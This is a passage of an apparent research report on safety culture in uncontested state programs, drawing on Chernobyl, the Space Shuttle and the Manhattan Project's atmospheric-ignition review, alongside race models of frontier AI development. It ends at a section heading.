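# Safety culture in monopoly and state-run technology programs without competitors

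## What safety culture means, and what it means to have no rivals

Governments have often put a dangerous technology in the hands of a single organization. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States, state bodies designed and ran the Soviet Union's nuclear power stations, and NASA ran the Space Shuttle. Such an organization may be more careful because nobody can get there first, or it may grow complacent because nobody can replace it. Much depends on its safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention it gives to safety when safety conflicts with its other goals.

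The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) attribute the pressure on safety work at the leading AI laboratories to commercial competition among a handful of them and to strategic rivalry between the United States and China. If they are right, at least part of that pressure should be absent for a sole developer, meaning the only organization able or allowed to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). The older monopolies offer some evidence of whether it would be.

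### Where the term comes from

The phrase "safety culture" dates from 1986. Four months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting with Soviet engineers. Its advisory group of safety experts then had about a week to write the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The group traced the root cause to the "human element" and concluded that formal procedures were not enough and that a plant also had to create and maintain a "nuclear safety culture". In practice this meant better training, a constant awareness among staff that any departure from procedure might matter, and internal and external audits to prevent the complacency that comes with routine operation.

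Five years later, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, defined safety culture as the traits and attitudes, in both organizations and individuals, that put the safety of a nuclear plant ahead of everything else, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". It depends both on managers, who provide policies, resources and clear lines of responsibility, and on how staff respond. The IAEA's advisory group expected everyone in the industry to claim that they already had such a culture.

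The 1986 report focused on the operators in the control room, but the same experts' 1992 report for the IAEA, *The Chernobyl Accident*, found the safety culture deficient across the Soviet organizations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. This matters for the study of monopolies because a culture can belong to a whole national program. Where one state designs, operates and inspects everything, there may be no outsider with different habits to notice what is wrong.

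The idea has since spread well beyond nuclear power but has not become much more exact. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide for the British rail industry, gives several competing definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and acknowledges that no universal one exists. Todd La Porte, a leading student of organizations with good safety records, warns in a NASA history volume that organizational culture in general is a "slippery concept". The IAEA's wording adds another difficulty because it defines safety culture as a good thing that a plant either has or lacks. In the neutral sense given at the start, every organization has a safety culture, and it may be a bad one.

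This vagueness invites circular reasoning. If the only sign of a poor culture is an accident, then blaming the accident on the culture explains nothing. An explanation needs signs that an observer could have seen before the accident. The 1991 report argues that attitudes, though intangible, produce tangible signs, and it ends with several pages of questions for finding them.

Who has the power to stop work is probably the most telling of these traces. After the Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA officials told investigators that any employee could halt an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that this was not true in practice. Only the year before, a task force had reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the power to halt a critical part of a mission. Such a function, called an independent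 safety authority, can stop work on safety grounds and does not answer to the managers responsible for schedule and cost. An outsider can check whether one exists by looking up who pays its staff and when it last stopped work.

Records of anomalies also provide evidence of safety culture. The IAEA asks whether staff report errors that did no harm, and whether the backlog of known defects and temporary fixes is growing. The treatment of dissenters is further evidence, including whether a junior employee can take a worry straight to the plant manager and whether managers reward people who do so. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted the US Navy's reactor program with NASA on this point. In the Navy program, when nobody offered a minority opinion, leaders held that management had to do the critical examination itself. At NASA, employees had trouble getting dissenting views up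 the hierarchy, even though the agency ran an anonymous reporting system.

### How caution wears away

An organization can have the right paperwork and offices and still drift toward an accident. This is usually called normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a plant might require its crew to shut down any pump that leaks a litre or more a day. The crew keeps running one that leaks two litres, nothing happens, and a year later they log three litres as normal.

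In *System Effects*, Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who coined the term, explains how competent engineers come to do this. Her evidence comes from the losses of *Challenger* in 1986 and, later, *Columbia*. The shuttle came back from every mission with something wrong, so a fault was not alarming in itself. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and the engineers concluded that they had solved the problem. Other warnings were weak, because an event seemed so unusual that nobody expected it to happen again. Others came so often that they reassured people, who took the repetition as proof that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Nobody hid the faults, and senior reviewers knew about them. But the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for the analysis, so each review confirmed the one before.

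Barkett and colleagues stress that this account does not depend on anyone having acted in bad faith. The people who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed it was safe. An organization therefore cannot protect itself simply by hiring honest people and making them follow the rules.

Production pressure, which is pressure to meet a date, an output or a budget, whatever its source, commonly gives an organization a reason not to stop and look for problems. For example, a crew might skip the last week of tests because a minister has promised electricity by the national holiday. Barkett and colleagues treat such pressure in AI mainly as a product of competition. Vaughan describes a different source at NASA, where meeting deadlines helped secure the money that Congress voted each year. Congress was NASA's sponsor, meaning whoever funds and authorizes a program and can cancel it. If a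 sponsor can create the same haste as a competitor, removing competitors removes only some of the haste.

In a cautious organization, engineers must show that a step is safe before anyone takes it. Under enough pressure, the burden of proof shifts, and they must show that the step is unsafe before anyone will stop it. For example, an engineer might ask for another week to test a valve, and her manager might reply that she has not proved it will fail. The official commission on *Challenger* found that NASA had put a contractor in this position, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) repeats the finding. The burden matters most when the evidence is thin, because whoever carries it loses the argument if nobody can prove anything either way.

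### Can good habits prevent accidents at all?

Scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether good organization can prevent serious accidents in hazardous systems. Charles Perrow, who developed his normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, thought that in some systems it could not. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes the theory in terms of two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads quickly to the rest. Where a system has both, serious accidents are "normal", and extra safeguards may only add to the complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium fitted inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan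 as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. High-reliability theorists replied by pointing to organizations that do hazardous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the traits that these theorists believe explain this success, including leaders who put safety first, redundant channels of communication and decision, authority for the people closest to a danger, and a habit of learning from near misses.

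Dulac and colleagues think both camps are wrong. They object that Perrow considered redundancy the only engineering remedy, when designers can also eliminate a hazard or loosen the coupling. They also argue that the other camp's model organizations were never the kind of system Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft well apart. Researchers in that camp studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could call off flying in bad weather without giving up much. The carrier example matters for monopolies because a carrier on exercise has few goals that compete with safety, whereas a bomb project or a Moon program exists to deliver something else.

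The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both theories. It found that the high-reliability work described the culture NASA ought to have well, and it took from Perrow the warning that added layers of protection can create new ways to fail. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) lean toward the organizational side in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that in disasters such as Bhopal, Fukushima and *Challenger*, the hazards were known beforehand, but social, political and economic factors kept anyone from acting on them.

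If Perrow is right, the number of competitors matters less for safety than the design of the machine. But if habits and priorities can prevent accidents, it matters a great deal whether a monopoly preserves them better than a race does.

### Three meanings of "no rivals"

A program can lack rivals in several senses, which are easily confused. It may be the only one in its country doing the work, so the government has no second laboratory, agency or company that could take over the job. Its leaders may not believe that another country could reach the goal first. Or its customers may have no alternative, so anyone who needs a launch or electricity must get it from this program or do without.

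NASA's history shows that a program can face schedule pressure even without a competitor. In the 1960s NASA had no competitor at home for the Moon landing, but it was in an open race with the Soviet Union. By the time of the *Columbia* accident, that race had ended with the Cold War. Yet the shuttle was then the only vehicle that could launch the remaining modules of the International Space Station, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how that dependence came to drive the launch schedule, since every late shuttle held up the station. The commission on *Challenger* had made a similar point in 1986, when it blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle for a "relentless pressure" to fly more often. In both cases the pressure came from the lack of an alternative to the shuttle.

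Conversely, a country may be years ahead of every other and still make two of its own laboratories compete.

A race-driven program is one whose leaders believe that a rival may reach the goal first. The label depends on their belief because people will hurry to beat an opponent who has already given up. An uncontested program has no rival that could reach the goal first or take over its work. Applying either label fairly means considering the home country, the foreign race and the customer separately, and reconsidering them when circumstances change, as they did for NASA. If a government merged its country's AI laboratories into one project, it would end the commercial contest that Barkett and colleagues describe but leave the contest between the United States and China unchanged.

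### The cases and their bias

This report draws its history from seven cases: the Manhattan Project, the British reactors at Windscale, the American and Soviet Moon programs, Soviet nuclear power, the Space Shuttle, NASA's crewed programs from 2010 to 2026, and the nuclear reactors and submarines of the US Navy. A state directed or paid for the work in each case. The cases were chosen largely because investigators or historians have been able to reconstruct much of how people weighed safety against other goals. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX for the same reason, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how the drift toward failure works but not how often it ends in failure.

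Most of the seven are well known because they ended in accidents. Monopolies that hurt nobody seldom attract inquiries, so this list makes monopolies look worse than they are. It includes the Navy's program as an example with a good record, but one success cannot correct that bias. Statistical studies of many organizations are a better guide to how often accidents happen.

Investigators also make mistakes. In 1986 the IAEA group, relying on what Soviet experts had told it, criticized the Chernobyl operators for running the reactor below the minimum permitted power level. By 1992 the IAEA had learned that the rules at the time set no such minimum.

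## Why the absence of rivals could make a developer careful or careless

There are good theoretical reasons to expect a developer without rivals to be either careful or careless. Models of technology races suggest that competition makes developers skimp on safety, so a developer without rivals ought to take its time. But economists have long suspected that monopolies are lazy, and a lazy developer may not look hard for faults.

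### How a race wears down safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

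Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are. The outcome then depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must drop its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, so overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest level of safety that gives the second team no reason to try, or *s* = 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

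With *e* = 0.5, a leader with a small margin of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A margin of 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.8, and with a margin of 0.5 or more the leader takes every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out the case of a single team, but it follows from their payoffs. A team with no rivals gains nothing by cutting safety, and its expected payoff equals its safety level, *s*, so it chooses *s* = 1.

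Adding teams also usually raises the risk of disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capability and enmity are both set at a maximum of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the figures rise to 67% and 83%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. They found one exception to this pattern, when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat many opponents than one.

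In most later models, competition favors speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

A race can also undo the benefits of safety research. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, neither state deploys it before fully mastering the technology. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. A discovery that cut the risk from just above 20% to just below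 17% would make each deployment safer but increase the overall danger, because both states would now deploy the most powerful version before mastering the technology.

Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It does not always happen. When the most powerful version is already safe enough for both states to use throughout, further improvements reduce the total risk. The percentages also depend on the other numbers in the example. But in this model, a state with no rival would have no reason to deploy early, because the only disadvantage of waiting is the chance that somebody else gets there first. It would wait until it had mastered the technology, at which point the model sets the risk of disaster to zero.

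Even a rival that is behind can add to the danger, however. Stafford and colleagues find that the risk is often lowest when the second state is too far behind to have much chance of winning. But if enmity is high and the second state could still catch up and win, it may gamble on a version of the technology it barely understands. The race would then be safer if the two states were level.

The lone team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves so well partly because of how they set up the payoffs. The team counts all of the harm from a disaster as its own loss, and the only drawback of taking precautions is that a rival could get ahead. Real precautions take money and time, and the people who decide on them may suffer only a small part of the harm if something goes wrong. For example, the director of a chemical plant might lose her job over a leak that kills hundreds of people in the next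 town.

If a developer counts only its own losses, even a comfortable lead may not make it fully careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms whose profits end if a disaster occurs. In the pattern of behavior it analyzes, the leading firm races some distance past the point where its technology stops being safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

### Why a monopoly might stop trying

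In 1935 the British economist John Hicks remarked that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A manager with no competitors can use the advantage to make more money or to work less.

Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that waste inside badly run firms, which he called X-inefficiency, does more damage than monopoly prices do. An earlier study had estimated that eliminating monopoly would raise US national income by no more than a thirteenth of one percent. The differences between well-run and badly run firms were far larger. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, yet for many years labor productivity at one was nearly double that at the other. New managers then took over the less productive refinery and quickly improved it with the same workers. Leibenstein thought firms work hard to remove this waste when competition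 or adversity forces them to, and otherwise let it grow.

His most suggestive evidence for thinking about safety comes from International Labour Organization missions, which often cut a firm's costs by more than a quarter through simple changes, such as rearranging the plant. When advisers went back to some of their projects in India and Pakistan a year or more later, they found that managers had returned to the old methods. If the same is true of safety reforms, an organization might adopt them while inspectors are watching and drop them afterwards.

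That is a big "if", because Leibenstein was writing about cost. He also admitted that his evidence was spotty and that he had not shown his cases to be typical. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, describes the "firestorm of criticism" that followed, led by the economist George Stigler. Slack can also either hurt or help safety. Looking for a hidden crack takes the same kind of effort as looking for a cheaper process, and a comfortable organization may do neither. But it may also have spare engineers and time, which a firm fighting for survival would probably cut.

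*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) offers better evidence about what protected managers do. It compares plants before and after some US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Once managers had this protection, wages rose, especially for white-collar staff, while productivity and profits fell. The managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. A manager who avoids new projects will not rush an untested reactor into service, but he may keep an old one running for too long. Protection from takeovers is different from protection from competitors, although both remove a threat to the manager's job.

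State organizations may have the added protection of government money. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied socialist economies, observed that state firms expected the government to cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. A firm in that position can survive mistakes that would bankrupt a private company, and its managers may gain more from good relations with the ministry than from fixing the plant. An accident might even bring in more money if the ministry pays for repairs and a larger safety department.

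Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways people can respond to an organization they are unhappy with, leaving it (exit) and complaining (voice). Passengers can avoid an airline they think is dangerous, but residents of a town with one power station can only complain, which is of little use if the danger is secret or too technical for them to see. Staff face a similar problem, since an engineer who quits the only laboratory in her field in protest may have to give up the field.

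Hirschman also saw a drawback to competition. Where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organization loses its best critics. A monopoly keeps these critics, but whether that makes it safer depends on whether it listens to them.

### Launching too soon and waiting too long

A monopoly can become careless through laziness, but it may also hurry because it still has a sponsor to please. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) develops a theory of reliability that covers two opposite errors and applies it to NASA. An agency can go ahead when it should have waited, or wait when it could safely have gone ahead. Heimann borrowed this distinction from type I and type II errors in statistics.

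Safeguards against approving a faulty launch tend to delay more sound ones. Suppose three reviewers must all approve a launch, and each misses a serious fault one time in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if each also raises a false alarm over one sound launch in twenty, together they will delay about 14% of sound launches. The protection is also weaker if the reviewers rely on the same engineers for their analysis, as Vaughan found at NASA.

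Sponsors want to avoid both delays and accidents. According to the publisher's summary of Heimann's later book on NASA and the US drug regulator, political superiors tell such agencies not to hold back important technologies and to make sure no major accident occurs. Sponsors punish an accident far more harshly than a delay, but they see and punish delays much more often. Everyone notices a missed launch date, and the legislature can ask about the cost the following week. A reckless launch, however, usually succeeds. If the chance of an accident is 4%, then on average 96 reckless launches in 100 will look like good decisions. And when a delay does prevent an accident, nobody can show that the accident would have happened.

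The balance can be different elsewhere. When a drug regulator approves a harmful medicine, its victims are easier to identify than patients who die waiting for a good one, unless those patients organize, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s. The balance may also change over time within one agency. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) describes "cycles of failure" that can trap an organization for political and organizational reasons. In one plausible version, a sponsor demands caution after an accident, then begins to question the slow pace after enough years without another.

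### An illustration: launch now or risk cancellation

A hypothetical calculation shows how a sponsor can make a monopoly hurry. A manager values a successful launch at *V* and cancellation of the program at zero, and would personally lose *L* in an accident. If she launches now, the chance of an accident is *p*₁. If she waits for more tests, it falls to *p*₂, but the sponsor may cancel the program in the meantime, with probability *q*.

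Launching now is worth *V* − *p*₁(*V* + *L*), because an accident costs her both the success and the penalty. Waiting is worth the same expression with the lower risk, multiplied by the chance that the program survives. She therefore does better by launching now when

*V* − *p*₁(*V* + *L*) > (1 − *q*)(*V* − *p*₂(*V* + *L*)).

Let *V*, her gain from a success, and *L*, her loss from an accident, both equal 1. Let the risk of an accident be 4% if she launches now and 1% if she waits. Launching now is worth 0.92, and waiting is worth 0.98 if the program is sure to survive. A cancellation risk of a little over 6% is enough to make her launch now, even though waiting would cut the risk of an accident by three quarters.

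The result changes if she feels more of the harm. At *L* = 10, launching now is better for her only if the risk of cancellation exceeds about 37%. If society as a whole would lose 100, launching now is worth −3.04 to society, and waiting is better whatever the value of *q*. Even the later launch has a slightly negative value for society, so further testing or no launch would be better.

The risk of losing to a rival enters the formula in the same place as the risk of losing the sponsor's funding. If *r* is the chance that a rival gets there first during the delay, and coming second is worth nothing to the manager, then waiting is worth (1 − *r*)(*V* − *p*₂(*V* + *L*)). Suppose she faces a 10% chance of losing the race and an independent 10% chance of losing her budget. Removing the rival raises the program's chance of surviving the delay from 81% to 90%. But with *V* and *L* at 1, she needs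 about 94% before waiting is worthwhile, so she launches early with or without the rival.

Risk compensation can also occur without a race. In a model where success is worth 1, cancellation 0 and an accident −1, a manager with no rival can launch now with a 4% risk of an accident, or wait until that risk falls to 1% but face a 5% risk of cancellation. She waits, because waiting is worth 0.931 and launching now is worth 0.92. If a new safety technique then cuts the present risk to 3% and leaves the later risk at 1%, launching now is worth 0.94, so she launches and accepts three times the accident risk she would have taken by waiting.

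For a manager who fears the disaster itself, a rival is a bigger threat than a sponsor who might cancel her program, because cancellation ends the danger while a rival who wins may cause the accident. Suppose she feels all of society's loss of 100 from an accident, a rival has an even chance of launching while she waits, and the rival's launch would carry a 10% risk of an accident that hurts everyone. Waiting is then worth about −5, compared with −3.04 for launching first, which keeps the rival out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument about AI, that even an enormous catastrophe may not deter racing if winner and loser both bear it. A monopoly removes this reason to hurry, but it does much less to slow a manager who mainly fears losing her program.

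All these calculations assume that the manager knows the risks. If she has come to believe, after several uneventful years, that the present risk is 1% when it is really 4%, she will see nothing to gain from waiting, and the slightest threat of cancellation will make her launch.

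## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project began as a race. Many of its scientists had fled Europe and feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test, and the project lost its only serious rival. Mostly the same people kept working at the laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, which allows a comparison of how they treated danger with and without a rival.

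### The fear of igniting the air

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Fusion releases energy by joining light ones, but it needs very high temperatures because nuclei repel each other. In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the new head of bomb design, met a small group of theoretical physicists in Berkeley. According to *Manhattan District History*, the official history of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the group spent much of the meeting on Edward Teller's idea of using a fission bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

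Teller then asked whether the same heat might ignite the atmosphere. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If each fusion heated its surroundings enough to cause another, the reaction would spread around the world.

Oppenheimer thought the danger serious enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory then responsible for the physics of the bomb. The two men discussed it at Compton's vacation home on a lake in Michigan and concluded that they needed more work to rule it out (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

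Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the stars, was skeptical from the start. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react. He also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Bethe remembered that he soon convinced Teller, and also Oppenheimer after Oppenheimer returned from Michigan. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos for a more thorough analysis.

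### Gains against losses

The best-known version of that treatment is report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. LA-602 compares the rate at which a patch of hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the patch cools and the reaction stops.

The gain per nitrogen nucleus is ½*N*⟨*σv*⟩*Q*, where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimeter of air, *σ* is the cross-section (the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another), *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* is the energy from one fusion. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds found at a given temperature. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

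Nobody had measured *σ* for nitrogen, so the three physicists chose values that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, however slowly the nuclei were moving. In another, the physicists allowed for the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. They set *Q* at 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, and assumed that all of it stayed in the air.

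Wiescher and Langanke explain that fusion products share their energy quickly with other nuclei and more slowly with electrons. The heated electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.

LA-602 calls the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and the reaction dies whenever this factor is above 1. The factor stays above 1 at every temperature but falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. That corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the temperature of air around an atomic bomb at roughly a million. Hawkins and colleagues report that at 3 MeV, still far hotter than any bomb could make the air, losses exceeded gains by a factor of 60.

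To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. Fast particles escape a small hot region before they can heat it, so LA-602 estimated that the region would need a radius of about 57 meters. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 metric tons of uranium or plutonium. The first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and only about one kilogram of it split. In an even larger fireball, escaping radiation would also carry away extra energy picked up from hot electrons, which would further protect against ignition.

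Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they could not rule out some less simple mode of burning. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might do catastrophic damage worldwide through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

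LA-602, the report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, came out on 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. The physicists had done the calculation before the test, though the report's date has caused some confusion about this. David Hawkins, who signed the preface to his volume of the official history eight days before LA-602 appeared, placed the calculation in the early period of the project and wrote that it had found the air could not ignite. But LA-602 does not show exactly what the physicists knew on the morning of the test. In October 1945 Edward Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safer by comparison.

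Bethe said that the possibility of the atmosphere catching fire never crossed his mind on the morning of the test, but not everyone there was as sure. Fermi had offered bets on whether it would happen, as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for an instant that it had happened when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

### Did Compton set a limit of three in a million?

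Many accounts of the episode give a numerical limit for the acceptable risk. Compton is supposed to have decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and to have gone ahead when the calculated chance was slightly lower. The story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. The figure has changed in retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, a limit nine times stricter.

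There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account of the interview. Much of what Buck quotes from Compton matches his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and Nautilus has questioned how much of the interview took place. The memoir gives a similar rule but no number. Compton writes that he and Oppenheimer agreed the bombs must never be made unless the calculations showed firmly that they could not explode the air or the sea.

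Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 1976 he wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also recalled that Compton never saw his calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, which would explain why Compton stayed worried for so long.

The physics supports Bethe on the narrower point. A calculation like the one in LA-602 produces a ratio of losses to gains, and a ratio of 60 does not mean a one-in-60 chance of disaster. To get a probability, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the argument was wrong, which LA-602 does not attempt. Compton may have mentioned a figure to Buck to convey how small a risk he would have accepted, but he probably never compared it with a calculated one.

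Bethe's certainty, however, seems to have grown over the years. Soon after the war, as Time reported, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In his 1946 article he saw no danger from any bomb built or designed by then, but he considered a detailed new check essential before testing an improved one.

### An able review with no outsiders

This safety review had real strengths. When a physicist raised an alarming possibility, his director immediately took it to the project's leaders. Compton rightly wanted evidence that the bomb was safe before anyone built it. The reviewers were among the most qualified in the world, and where they lacked data they assumed the worst.

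But all of them worked for the project. Konopinski belonged to Teller's group, and Compton was responsible for producing the plutonium. The project had no independent safety authority, and secrecy kept outside physicists from examining the problem. In March 1946, after the bomb had become public, Percy Bridgman, an outsider who won that year's Nobel Prize in physics, wrote to Bethe about the danger that the tests planned at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific could ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak".

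Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds first measured the nitrogen reaction in the 1950s, with a machine they built for the purpose at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody told them directly why their data mattered. A history from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant where they worked, records that they found the cross-section too small to make ignition a credible threat. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory ran the problem again on modern computers. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reports that his staff assumed a cross-section five times the size of the nuclei and an explosion equal to 375 million tons of TNT. In the calculation, the reactions in the air still died out in a tiny fraction of a second, after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy.

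The wartime physicists were right, but weapons physicists of the same caliber, also working in secret, later got a nuclear calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from that year, cites press reports that the bomb's makers had expected four to six megatons and got about fourteen. The official figure is now fifteen. The designers had expected only the lighter of the two forms of lithium in the fuel to produce tritium, an ingredient of the fusion reaction, but the heavier form produced it too. Fallout reached the inhabited islands of Rongelap and Utirik and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

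The Bravo designers were making their best guess at a yield, whereas LA-602 tried to set an upper limit on a danger and left a wide margin. A bomb three times stronger than expected would have stayed well within that margin. But the Bravo error came from overlooking a reaction, and an upper limit covers only the reactions that somebody has thought of. LA-602 acknowledged this when it mentioned some other mode of burning. Setting an upper limit also requires a well-tested theory, which physicists had for colliding nuclei and AI developers may not have for their systems.

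### After Germany's defeat

By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers in Europe had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when he learned this. Almost everybody else stayed, and the work sped up. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he did not think the laboratory ever worked harder to speed things up than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan.

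The project had reasons to hurry that did not depend on a German bomb. The schedule depended on when the factories would deliver enough uranium and plutonium, and after that date, in the words of the official history, every month's delay "had to be counted as a loss to the war", which was still being fought against Japan. The project also had to satisfy its government sponsor. In March 1945 James Byrnes, the head of war mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching two billion dollars and that a failure would bring relentless investigation.

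Hawkins and colleagues record that in January 1945 the laboratory's Research Division began helping to prepare a test already planned for July. The Potsdam conference made it very hard to put the test off by even a few days. President Truman was to meet Stalin and Churchill there, outside Berlin, in the middle of July, and he wanted to know by then whether the bomb worked. Forecasters expected the best weather between 18 and 21 July, but General Leslie Groves, the project's military commander, held to the 16th, the day before the conference opened. Thunderstorms arrived during the night before the test. Rain could have brought radioactive dust down in concentrated patches, so Groves and Oppenheimer waited, but only for an hour and a half.

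The project took less care over radioactive dust from the test than over the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Theorists at Los Alamos studied where plutonium and fission products would go in the cloud, and the official history calls this work essential for protecting personnel. But two of them, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had trouble getting colleagues to take fallout seriously in the last months before the test. Groves worried about secrecy. When James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, brought him a safety plan that covered evacuation, Groves asked whether he was some kind of propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. Groves eventually approved precautions, including monitors and about 160 soldiers with trucks to move people if necessary.

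The soldiers evacuated nobody for the Trinity test. The cloud drifted northeast over ranches, and fallout burned the backs of cattle. The day after the test, monitors found a family living in one of the most contaminated places and left them there without saying what had happened. The Army announced that an ammunition store had blown up. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been a potentially very dangerous hazard over a band about 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He advised that any future test be held at least 150 miles from where people lived.

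The difference may be due to who would have suffered. Fire in the atmosphere would have killed the physicists and generals along with everybody else, which is close to the assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model that the team bears the whole loss from a disaster. Fallout mainly threatened ranchers who did not know about the test and so could not object. The firm test date also worked against the ranchers' safety, but it did not affect the question of atmospheric ignition, which the physicists believed they had settled years before.

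### Two deaths after the war

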